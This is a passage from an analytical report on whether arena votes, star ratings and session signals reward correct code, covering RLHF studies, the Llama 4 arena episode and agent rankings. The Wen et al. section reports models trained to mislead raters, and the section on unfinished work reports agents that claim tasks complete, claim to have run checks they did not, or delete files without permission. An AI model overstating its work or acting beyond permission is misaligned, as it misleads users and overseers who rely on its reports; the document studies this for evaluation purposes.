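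Wen and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024. They used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate the reference solutions. Then they trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

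The researchers wanted the reward to resemble a human judgement, but they had too few judgements of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts. Different raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with true correctness.

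For the main experiment, the team hired 20 raters, gave each ten practice programs and kept the ten raters who worked honestly and carefully. Those ten were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. They judged programs for 250 sampled problems without knowing whether a program came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and nobody saw the same problem twice. The website blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. They rated their confidence that each program was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

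After reinforcement learning, the share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. Raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model failed both before and after training, raters wrongly approved 47.9% of programs, up from 29.6%.

The raters were still careful with the later programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Nine of the ten made more errors than before, but with so few raters, the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

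By the reasoning above, the original 29.6% reflects the raters' trust and the difficulty of the task, since the model had only learned to imitate correct solutions. Only the additional 18 points look like sycophancy.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, so they did not fool people by looking more attractive. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers usually divide a task, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Raters who could not follow the code relied on running tests. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests these raters wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first one. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for, such as reading past the end of a list.

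In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier version passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained version passed only 26.8%. The earlier version was clearly organised, so the error was easy to find. The trained version was written as nested loops and conditions, and it passed every test the rater tried.

This is good evidence that people can be misled by training aimed at their usual checks, but it is less direct evidence against votes. The reward came from two automatic tests, so a developer who relied on a very short test suite could run into the same problem. Raters also judged programs one at a time rather than choosing between two. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all of a problem's tests, correctness improved and false approvals rose far less. This suggests that the shallowness of the check mattered more than whether a person or a computer did it.

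In a companion experiment that did use arena votes, the team trained a reward model on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, then used that to train a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each answer. False approvals rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, again with little change in correctness.

That result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained was given so little of it that, in 86–88% of cases, it could not have worked out the answer. Training therefore offered little reward for accuracy, and the model could only learn to be persuasive. The original paper did not mention either restriction. Its first author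 told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that human judges in earlier work had not been given the full passage either.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and revised the prompts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had ended at about 50%. The result shows that training on a reward model built from arena votes can improve accuracy when the truth is available to both the reward model and the model being trained. But because they changed several things at once and did not repeat the human ratings, it doesn't show that raters would no longer be misled.

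The programming experiment had similar but milder flaws. During training, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for this task, so the rise in false approvals on programs is neither replicated nor refuted, and its size is uncertain. The models were small even for 2024, and they wrote single programs instead of working as agents.

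### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Chatbot Arena rank for one of them, Maverick. The version that earned second place was an "experimental chat version", not the one people could download. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell to fifth place with style control switched on.

After complaints from users, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could read the answers. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also added the downloadable version to the ranking and said it would change its policies. A few days later, that version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

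Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". But there was no notice that the result did not apply to the model readers could download.

The episode shows that a developer can raise a model's ranking a great deal by tuning it for votes. It also suggests that style control catches only part of the effect, since it moved the chat version down three places, while the downloadable version ranked 30 places lower. The comparison is rough, because the two versions may have differed in more than style, and a modest difference in rating can cover many places in the middle of the table. Voters liked the chat version much more than the downloadable one, but they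 were judging chat answers, and nobody showed that it was worse at programming.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Meta privately tested many model versions before it published a score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies had supplied the unnamed models. They counted 27 models from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on the image ranking. They did not count unnamed models on Arena's code rankings, so the extent of private testing there is unknown.

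Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the site, and they disclosed this interest. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its competitors.

A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains in two ways. Some versions score well by luck, and some really do appeal more to voters. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ and follow a normal distribution, then

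expected best score ≈ average score + c × σ

The factor c rises with the number of versions, from about 0.6 for two to 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. The gain therefore depends heavily on σ, and the two sides disagree about how large σ is. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures imply a σ of roughly 65 and 27, respectively.

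Arena objected that the critics had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This implies a spread (σ) of about 5 points, which is close to what chance alone would produce with that many votes. Arena added that the gain from luck shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after the release. It considered any remaining gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

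Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, and the gap is indeed ordinary noise. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that is allowed to hide the lower score can benefit from this noise, at least until more votes arrive.

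They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to be candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A difference this large is less likely to be due to chance. Voters seem to have clearly preferred one version, although the two looked similarly good on the company's own measures.

Arena's defence is limited because extra votes remove the effect of luck but do not change what voters like. The selection helped users if the winning version was more accurate. But if it had a more agreeable tone instead, the company chose it for polish, and its rating will stay high however many people vote. Neither side's analysis shows which is more common.

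They also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena said that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It still agreed to state the rules more clearly. Arena also said that when a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

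The study also examined access to data, since a company receives the requests that users send to its models and can learn from them what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of comparisons, whereas the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that the largest companies often have several of them.

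Arena also objected that the study gave open models a share of only 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. The study's figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights brings the total to nearly 39%.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings if users' requests later change, because retired models aren't tested on the new ones. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

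To see how much a developer could gain from arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only how much of the training data came from the arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
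|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the model had adapted to the arena without improving in general. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of requests with an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have voted.

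Arena's objection is fair, and MMLU is also a poor test of the critics' conclusion, because a model can become much more helpful with open-ended requests without knowing more facts. The gain might come from a more appealing style, from familiarity with the kinds of request that arena users make, or from better answers. Separating these explanations for code would require running programs written by all three copies on tests that none of the copies had seen in training.

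## The case for judging whole work sessions instead of pairs

Two outputs become hard to compare when a code agent works for an hour, though supporters and critics of voting both assume that someone can compare them. Suppose the bill-splitting page grows into an application with user accounts, card payments and a history of past dinners, and one user supervises two agents building it side by side. One agent stops to ask which payment service to use, while the other picks one and breaks the login page. The user answers the first and corrects the second. After ten such exchanges the agents have received different instructions, so a vote no longer compares their work on the same request.

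To vote head-to-head on a whole coding job, users have to choose between two large folders of code. In one week of Agent Mode, where people hand whole jobs to a single agent, Arena counted about 1,000 new lines of code per coding session. In 8% of recent sessions, the model was reading at least a million tokens of accumulated material by the final turn.

The alternative is to give each person one agent, let them work as usual, and record how it goes. A session can expose defects that a quick comparison would miss. For example, suppose an agent types the same service charge into nine places in the code. If the user's sixth message asks for a different charge and the agent updates only eight of those places, the user will see wrong totals in a program they rely on.

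A user with one agent has nothing to compare it with. Chatbot Arena's founders chose pairs because strangers don't share a grading standard, and the same problem arises when each user grades a single agent's session.

### Random assignment in Agent Arena

Arena addresses this by assigning models at random. It opened Agent Mode on 4 June 2026, together with a ranking called Agent Arena, according to its *Product Changelog*. When a session starts, the site randomly picks the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The user doesn't learn its name, even after giving feedback. Random assignment spreads strict users and hard jobs across the models, just as it spreads sicker patients across the groups in a drug trial. With enough sessions, a difference in average results must come from the models.

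The one exception is that Arena may switch to a different model mid-session if a response is likely to fail. This helps the user, but it could inflate the scores of unreliable models if those sessions still count in their favour.

The first version of the ranking used five signals. Three depend on people's reactions, and two on what happened when the agent used its tools:

| Signal in June 2026 | What it measured | Source |
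|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | Person |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints | Person |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Person |
| Bash recovery | How many further shell commands the agent needed after causing an error | Environment |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Environment |

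For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than a baseline in which every model is equally likely to run the session. With K models,

effect of a model = its average result − (sum of all K models' average results) / K

Suppose users approve 70% of tasks with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The baseline is 60%, so the effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. The baseline stays at 60% even if A has run 8,000 sessions and the others 1,000 each. Pooling all the sessions would raise the average to 67% and shrink A's apparent effect to +3 points, because A ran 80% of the sessions.

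The effects are relative, like the ratings in a voting arena. If a fourth model joins with an approval rate of 80%, the baseline rises to 65% and the first three models drop to +5, −5 and −15, even though they haven't changed. Here, though, Arena also has each model's own success rate, which it needs to calculate the effect.

Arena gives recent sessions more weight, then averages the effects across the signals. The same method could estimate the effect of a system prompt or a set of tools if Arena randomised those too, but the ranking has covered only orchestrators so far. Programming is also a minority of the work. Of 160,480 tasks in one week, 17.5% involved writing code and 8.9% debugging it, and the rest were research, planning, documents, images and other jobs. An overall lead may therefore be weak evidence of coding ability, and Arena added separate categories only in August.

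### What Arena changed, and why

Two of the five signals had a flaw that random assignment could not fix. One was steerability, which measured only how the agent responded after a user corrected it. Suppose two agents each take 100 turns. The first needs 20 corrections and fixes 16 of the problems at once, scoring 80%. The second needs four corrections and fixes three at once, scoring 75%. The first agent scores higher, even though its user had to correct it five times as often.

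On 30 September 2026, Arena acknowledged that the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it. The revised signal covers every turn that Arena can judge and counts repeated corrections more heavily than one that the agent resolves immediately.

Bash recovery had the same flaw, since a session without errors earned nothing. It also relied on simple rules that counted empty searches as failures and missed errors inside chains of commands. On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and began counting failures per command, with an LLM judge deciding which failures were the agent's fault. Many models changed rank, which showed that the signal had depended a good deal on how Arena defined an error, even though it had seemed objective.

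The Agent Arena Index, which Arena introduced on 18 November, gives equal weight to four signals: Task Completion (the new name for confirmed success), Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. Arena no longer lists tool hallucination among them. People's reactions therefore make up three quarters of the nominal weight, up from three fifths in June.

The remaining quarter doesn't test the software either. A failed shell command shows that the agent made a mistake along the way, but the agent may still have built a perfect application. An agent can also run every command without an error and produce a page that loses a cent. The index measures how smoothly the work went and how the user felt about it, and whether that amounts to correctness depends on how much users notice.

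### Star ratings and predicted ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, also assigned versions of an agent at random, but they asked users for a rating of one to five stars. Their agent was OpenHands, an open-source code agent that people were using for their own projects. They asked for a rating each time the agent finished a stretch of work and stopped, and averaged the ratings if a user gave several in one session.

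Most people ignored the request. From more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, the study obtained 1,747 rated ones, or about 5%. The researchers' method, called PULSE, tries to get some use out of the others. They trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether it had pushed code to a shared repository. They then combined real and predicted ratings for each version of the agent:

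estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the rated sessions average 4.0 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.1 for those sessions but 3.9 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions probably went a little better than the rest, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate falls to 3.9. If the model's predictions are half a star too high everywhere, the error cancels out when one predicted average is subtracted from the other. The better the predictions track real ratings, the larger λ can be.

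Chen and colleagues report that this narrowed their confidence intervals by 39.5% on average. Collecting more data would have required about 2.7 times as many ratings to do the same. For Claude Sonnet 4 against the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the interval for the difference in satisfaction was −4% to 12% before and 2% to 8% after, so an inconclusive result became significant.

That gain is hard to explain, because the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. By the standard formula for this method, a correlation that low narrows an interval by about 4%, whereas narrowing it by 40% takes a correlation of roughly 0.8. The researchers used a single prediction model throughout, so it may have been trained on some of the ratings it later helped to estimate. This could explain the discrepancy, because the model would then look more accurate than it is and the true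 intervals would be wider. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but people who gave ratings had sent noticeably more messages.

The choice of model affected user satisfaction most. Satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%.

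The researchers compared these preferences with seven benchmarks, matching each one to the user sessions that most resembled it. Positive numbers favour GPT-5 over Claude Sonnet 4:

| Type of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference on benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated builds and tests | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Writing tests | +4.0% | +21.8% |
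| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. Benchmark results and user preferences differed most on writing code from scratch, which is also the type of task closest to what people request on Code Arena.

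Chen and colleagues describe the two columns as negatively correlated, with a coefficient of −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers give about +0.3. With only seven pairs, and as few as 35 ratings behind some of them, none of these values is clearly different from zero. The study supports the modest claim that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee happier users, but it doesn't show that higher scores go with less happy users.

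User behaviour is even harder to interpret than star ratings. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, and the researchers suggest that people were giving up. Users sent more messages to the agent that showed its plan, which the researchers interpreted as better engagement. Yet in a sample of 20 badly rated sessions, a high number of messages often meant that the user was struggling with failed tests and missing software. A short session can mean that the agent finished quickly or that the user gave up, so message counts need an independent check on the result.

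### Counting corrections alongside correctness

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed real work sessions with new agents. They started with 11,260 recorded conversations between programmers and code agents, and kept only the 109 (about 1%) in which they could restore the original code and identify what the user wanted.

The original users could no longer respond, so a language model played their part. After each of the agent's turns, this simulated user received a summary of the agent's work, the original user's goals and the situations in which that user had spoken up. It could then stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to look at something outside the code. Four annotators compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

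Wu and colleagues score the final code and the user's effort separately. For correctness, an LLM judge inspects the code, using the results of executable tests as evidence, and decides whether it meets each goal on a weighted list fixed in advance. A run succeeds if it earns at least 85% of the weight. The measure of effort is

User Correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

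A nudge hints at a problem without saying that the work is wrong. New requests don't count, so an agent isn't penalised because its user thought of another feature. The researchers ran seven models twice on every task:

| Model | Successful runs | User Correction | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
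| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

The success rates look low partly because the goals are strict. Where the researchers could recover the code from the original sessions, it passed only about 78% of the time.

Across the seven models, User Correction and success had a correlation of −0.92, so agents that needed less correcting tended to produce better code. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge agents by how a session feels to the user. But the pattern comes mostly from the best model and the two weakest. Among the four in between, the two with higher success rates needed slightly more correction.

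Unlike a person, the simulated user can't see the screen. It reads only text and tool output, so an attractive page can't sway it. It also gets a summary of the changes after every turn, which many real users would never read. The high correlation shows that corrections can track correctness when whoever makes them is attentive and knows what the finished work should do, but real users may let more errors pass.

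### Unfinished work reported as complete

The main objection to judging whole sessions is that users who can't tell that something is missing will approve the work, just as they would vote for it. The agent's own report may mislead them. In the screenshot that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their rating system, the request for a star rating appears directly below a message in which the agent says that everything "has been thoroughly tested" and is ready for production. A user who believes that message will base part of the rating on the agent's assessment of its own work.

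Arena studied its agent sessions and found that agents usually cover every part of a request. Those that fall short typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents the work as finished when it could have disclosed the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing".

Bluffing could distort a ranking. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. The first admits its failures, and users disapprove of all of them, so its approval rate is 70%. The second always reports success, and users catch only half of its failures, so its approval rate is 85%. It leads by 15 points with the same quality of work. Random assignment doesn't help, because the difference comes from the agents themselves.

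In October 2026 Arena began to measure such behaviour directly with its Alignment Index, which covers three kinds of failure: taking actions beyond what the user asked for or allowed, wrongly attributing something to the user, and "deceptive completion", or claiming that a task is complete when it isn't. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

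The index is separate from the main ranking, so a false claim that a user believes can still raise an agent's Task Completion score while lowering its score on the index.

How much overselling matters depends on how common it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling of results in 1.8% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that also supplied 48 of the tasks in *SWE-Together*. If the same rate held on Agent Arena, and users approved the work in every oversold session, overselling would raise the average approval rate by less than two points, much less than in the invented example. It could still reorder models with similar scores if some oversell far more than others, and milder exaggeration would add to the effect.

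False claims are also the easier part of the problem, because anyone with the session log can check whether an agent ran the tests it says it ran. But suppose the agent tests the bill-splitting page only with amounts that divide evenly, and truthfully reports that the shares add up. The log contains no false statement or shell error, yet the user approves a page that still loses a cent when the amount doesn't divide evenly.

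## Do votes favour the program that works?

A person supervising one agent may approve a faulty page because they have nothing to compare it with. A voter sees two pages and may choose the working one, if only by luck. To measure how often voters choose the working page, researchers need pairs in which they already know which one works.

### Pairs with a known answer

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built such pairs and had software developers judge them. For correctness, they used 660 pairs of short Python functions. In each pair, a person wrote the reference solution and a language model wrote the other function, which failed at least one test. The tests came from EvalPlus, which adds many cases to two older benchmarks to catch subtle bugs.

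Another 352 pairs concerned efficiency, measured by the number of instructions the processor carries out. The remaining 207 concerned security. In each of these, one version had a weakness that a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it) had flagged, and the other was GPT-4o's repair, which the analyser accepted.

Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Nearly all of the team had programmed for more than two years. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, for a total of 23.4 person-minutes per pair. The researchers had removed the comments from the code so that a reassuring explanation could not sway them.

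The published accuracy was 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. These figures count a pair as half right if the developers saw no difference. Liu and colleagues also report how much of each score came from such pairs, which makes it possible to separate the three outcomes:

| Quality | Chose the better program | Saw no difference | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
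| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

When the developers thought one function was more correct than the other, they were right 93% of the time. But they failed to pick out the working function in about a quarter of the pairs, mostly because the two looked equally good to them.

They did worse on the other two qualities. On efficiency, they chose the slower program in one pair out of five. On security, they called almost three quarters of the pairs equally secure, although one version in each had a known weakness. In one of the few pairs where they chose, all three preferred the version that passes text to the system's command line, where an attacker could add commands. No developer reported low confidence in any category.

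The errors the developers missed in correctness pairs were often small. One task was to count lower-case letters that met a certain condition, and all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case". In another pair, one function gave a wrong answer only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell the two apart. They did better when they had to follow the logic of a whole function. For example, they chose correctly between two functions that extended a word into a palindrome and differed only in the direction of a search.

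Language models took the same test, and the best scored 68.9% on correctness, well below the developers, and 99.5% on security, far above them. These were 2024 models, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The human results are more likely to still hold, since people probably read code about as well now as they did then.

In several ways the developers had an easier job than arena voters. They judged one quality at a time, saw no comments or page design, and had two colleagues who could outvote them if they made a mistake. They also took far longer. At 7.8 minutes each, the 391,241 votes Code Arena had collected by June 2026 would have taken about 51,000 hours. But the developers were comparing short functions with subtle bugs, while a voter on a web arena will often see at once that a button does nothing, so the 84.9% is not a direct estimate of how well arena voters do.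 It does show that a group of careful programmers can miss a wrong answer even when judging only correctness.

Liu and colleagues also ran a small exercise that was closer to an arena vote. They took 309 programming tasks, had one model write two quite different solutions to each, and asked three developers from the same team which one they would use, without stating a criterion. The developers expressed a preference without any conflict on only 145 pairs. On the rest, they disagreed or saw a tie.

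### Voters who can run the programs

On BigCodeArena, voters can run both programs before they choose. Over five months from February 2025, Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 sessions across ten models from more than 500 internet addresses. For the ranking, they kept only conversations of at least two turns in which the code had run. This left 4,731 votes, with at least 700 for each model. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close behind, and the Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 came last.

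The site also recorded how people used the running applications. Of 5,557 interactions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Users of applications built with React, the most common type, clicked about six times and pressed 12 keys on average. This is enough to check whether a form opens and a button responds, but it leaves little time to try unusual inputs.

Zhuo and colleagues describe one user who asked for an event planner. The user picked a date and a time, added a video call link and typed a placeholder name, apparently to check that the form would create an event. In the next message, the user called the interface "very boring looking" and asked for emojis, fun graphics and exciting colours. The user had tested the program only with an ordinary event, so a planner that accepts events on 31 February would have passed.

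The site's optional verdicts on separate qualities, unlike a single vote, let a voter record that one program works better and the other looks better. These verdicts are still opinions, and a voter who misses a bug will not mark the program down for it.

To check the quality of the votes, two experienced programmers repeated 470 of the comparisons without knowing the original votes. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each pair. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, which is close to how often they agreed with each other (83.2%). This is good evidence against careless or random voting. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because the programmers also gave an overall preference and had no tests to compare it with, so they and the original voters could have preferred the same nicer page and missed the same bug.

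Zhuo and colleagues think people judge code better when they can run it. This is plausible, but the votes don't test it, because the researchers did not randomly assign some voters to see only the source code, and they left sessions without execution out of the ranking. An experiment could show the same pairs of programs to two groups, let only one group run them, and count how often each group chose the program that passed a hidden set of tests. Zhuo and colleagues also found that most LLM judges matched the voters' choices more often when given the results of running the code, but this agreement doesn't show that either the judges or the voters were right.

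### How closely the rankings follow tests

If voters mostly choose the program that works, models that pass more tests should also rank higher in an arena. Zhuo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between their ranking and BigCodeBench's. *Copilot Arena*'s correlations with three test-based benchmarks were all close to zero.

The data are too limited to show that BigCodeArena's voters were better at recognising correct programs because they could run them. With ten models at most, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.8. The two arenas also differed in their models, their tasks and the amount of code people judged.

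The other comparisons in the same analysis also suggest caution:

| BigCodeArena's ranking compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding requests | 0.68 |
| WebDev Arena | 0.50 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.43 |

WebDev Arena also let people vote on running applications, but its ranking correlated with BigCodeArena's only slightly better than a ranking by unit tests did. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.68 when Zhuo and colleagues used only BigCodeArena's votes on plain web pages, so the choice of tasks seems to matter a good deal, as it did in *Copilot Arena*. A low correlation between votes and tests does not show that voters ignore correctness, because two sets of votes can differ almost as much.

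These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025. They don't show how closely current Code Arena ratings match test results, because today's models work as agents and build much larger programs. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that voters favour working programs. Newer models tend to write more reliable code and also design better pages, so a ranking based purely on looks could still agree quite well with one based on tests.

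### Agents that operate a computer

In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked voters to judge correctness as well as choose a winner. The agents operate a desktop computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A user sets a task, such as posting a CV to a jobs channel in the messaging program Slack. Two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both attempts and votes.

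The researchers collected 3,418 votes on 12 agents and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, unsuitable tasks and faulty recordings. The voters were 237 members of the public and 821 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Eight of the agents show the pattern:

| Agent | Rating | Attempts that voters marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
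| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.98 across all 12 agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness is the main influence on people's preferences. Speed mattered little. When voters marked both attempts as correct, the winner took about one fewer step and two fewer seconds on average, and the faster agent did not consistently win.

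However, the correctness figures came from the voters. After watching the recordings, each voter used the same form to choose a winner and mark each attempt as correct, partially correct or wrong. No script checked whether the CV had reached the right channel. A voter who liked one agent may have been more generous in judging its result. If the voter missed an agent's mistake, its rating and its correctness score could both end up too high. The correlation therefore shows only that people prefer the agent they believe succeeded, and that agent may not have.

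Wang and colleagues had three other people label 100 recordings independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, so the verdicts reflected more than individual whim. But all three watched the same recordings and would have missed anything the recordings didn't show.

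The researchers studied 100 cases closely and found that voters sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to recover from a mistake. Voting for partial progress is sensible, since an unfinished spreadsheet is more useful than none. Agents also won most often when they asked the user one or two questions, rather than none or many. A rating in this arena therefore reflects how an agent worked as well as how often it finished.

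There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over to source code. Most of the tasks involved finding information or creating documents and images, and only about 12% were technical or specialised. A voter can see whether an agent has put a file in a chat channel, but a program may run perfectly throughout the vote and fail a month later on an untried input. The recordings were also less informative when part of the work happened off screen. CoAct-1 can write code and call other software as well as click, and Wang and colleagues found that the recordings did not show some of its errors in choosing tools. Voters could see the poor results of those errors but not their cause, and a hidden bug in a program may have no visible result at all.

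### Faults that a screenshot hides

Comments from professional annotators suggest which faults people find hard to judge by eye. In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to build and modify websites and compared it with four other models on 40 tasks. Annotators with web development experience judged the resulting 160 pairs, using the list of requirements and screenshots of both sites, without the models' names. They were told to check the requirements first and consider appearance only afterwards.

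According to the annotators' comments, disagreements were mostly about interactive features, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly or whether the site displayed a message when it blocked an action that went over a limit. Dou and colleagues note that people can settle such questions only by using the application.

For their main results, the researchers had an LLM judge operate each site and work through a hidden checklist. A requirement counted as met only if the site earned full marks on every item under it. This judge found several faults that a screenshot of the finished page would not reveal:

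- A dashboard for shop managers let users put up to six shops on a watch list. It correctly refused a seventh, but didn't tell the user why.
- Thirteen models modified the same school website, and the finished pages looked nearly identical. The share of requirements they met ranged from 100% to 20%. One of the better versions failed because it mishandled the case in which a user removes every saved article.
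- A site selling handwritten mail calculated prices correctly for four of the five quantities on the checklist. For 499 postcards, it should have shown $344.31 but displayed "$344.30.9999999992724".

The postcard price is a real example of a fault like the missing cent. Twelve of the 14 models that delivered this site lost marks on the price calculation. A voter who ordered 100 or 500 postcards from the WebCoder version would have seen a correct price. The fault is obvious to anyone who enters 499, but few people would choose that number unless they were looking for errors.

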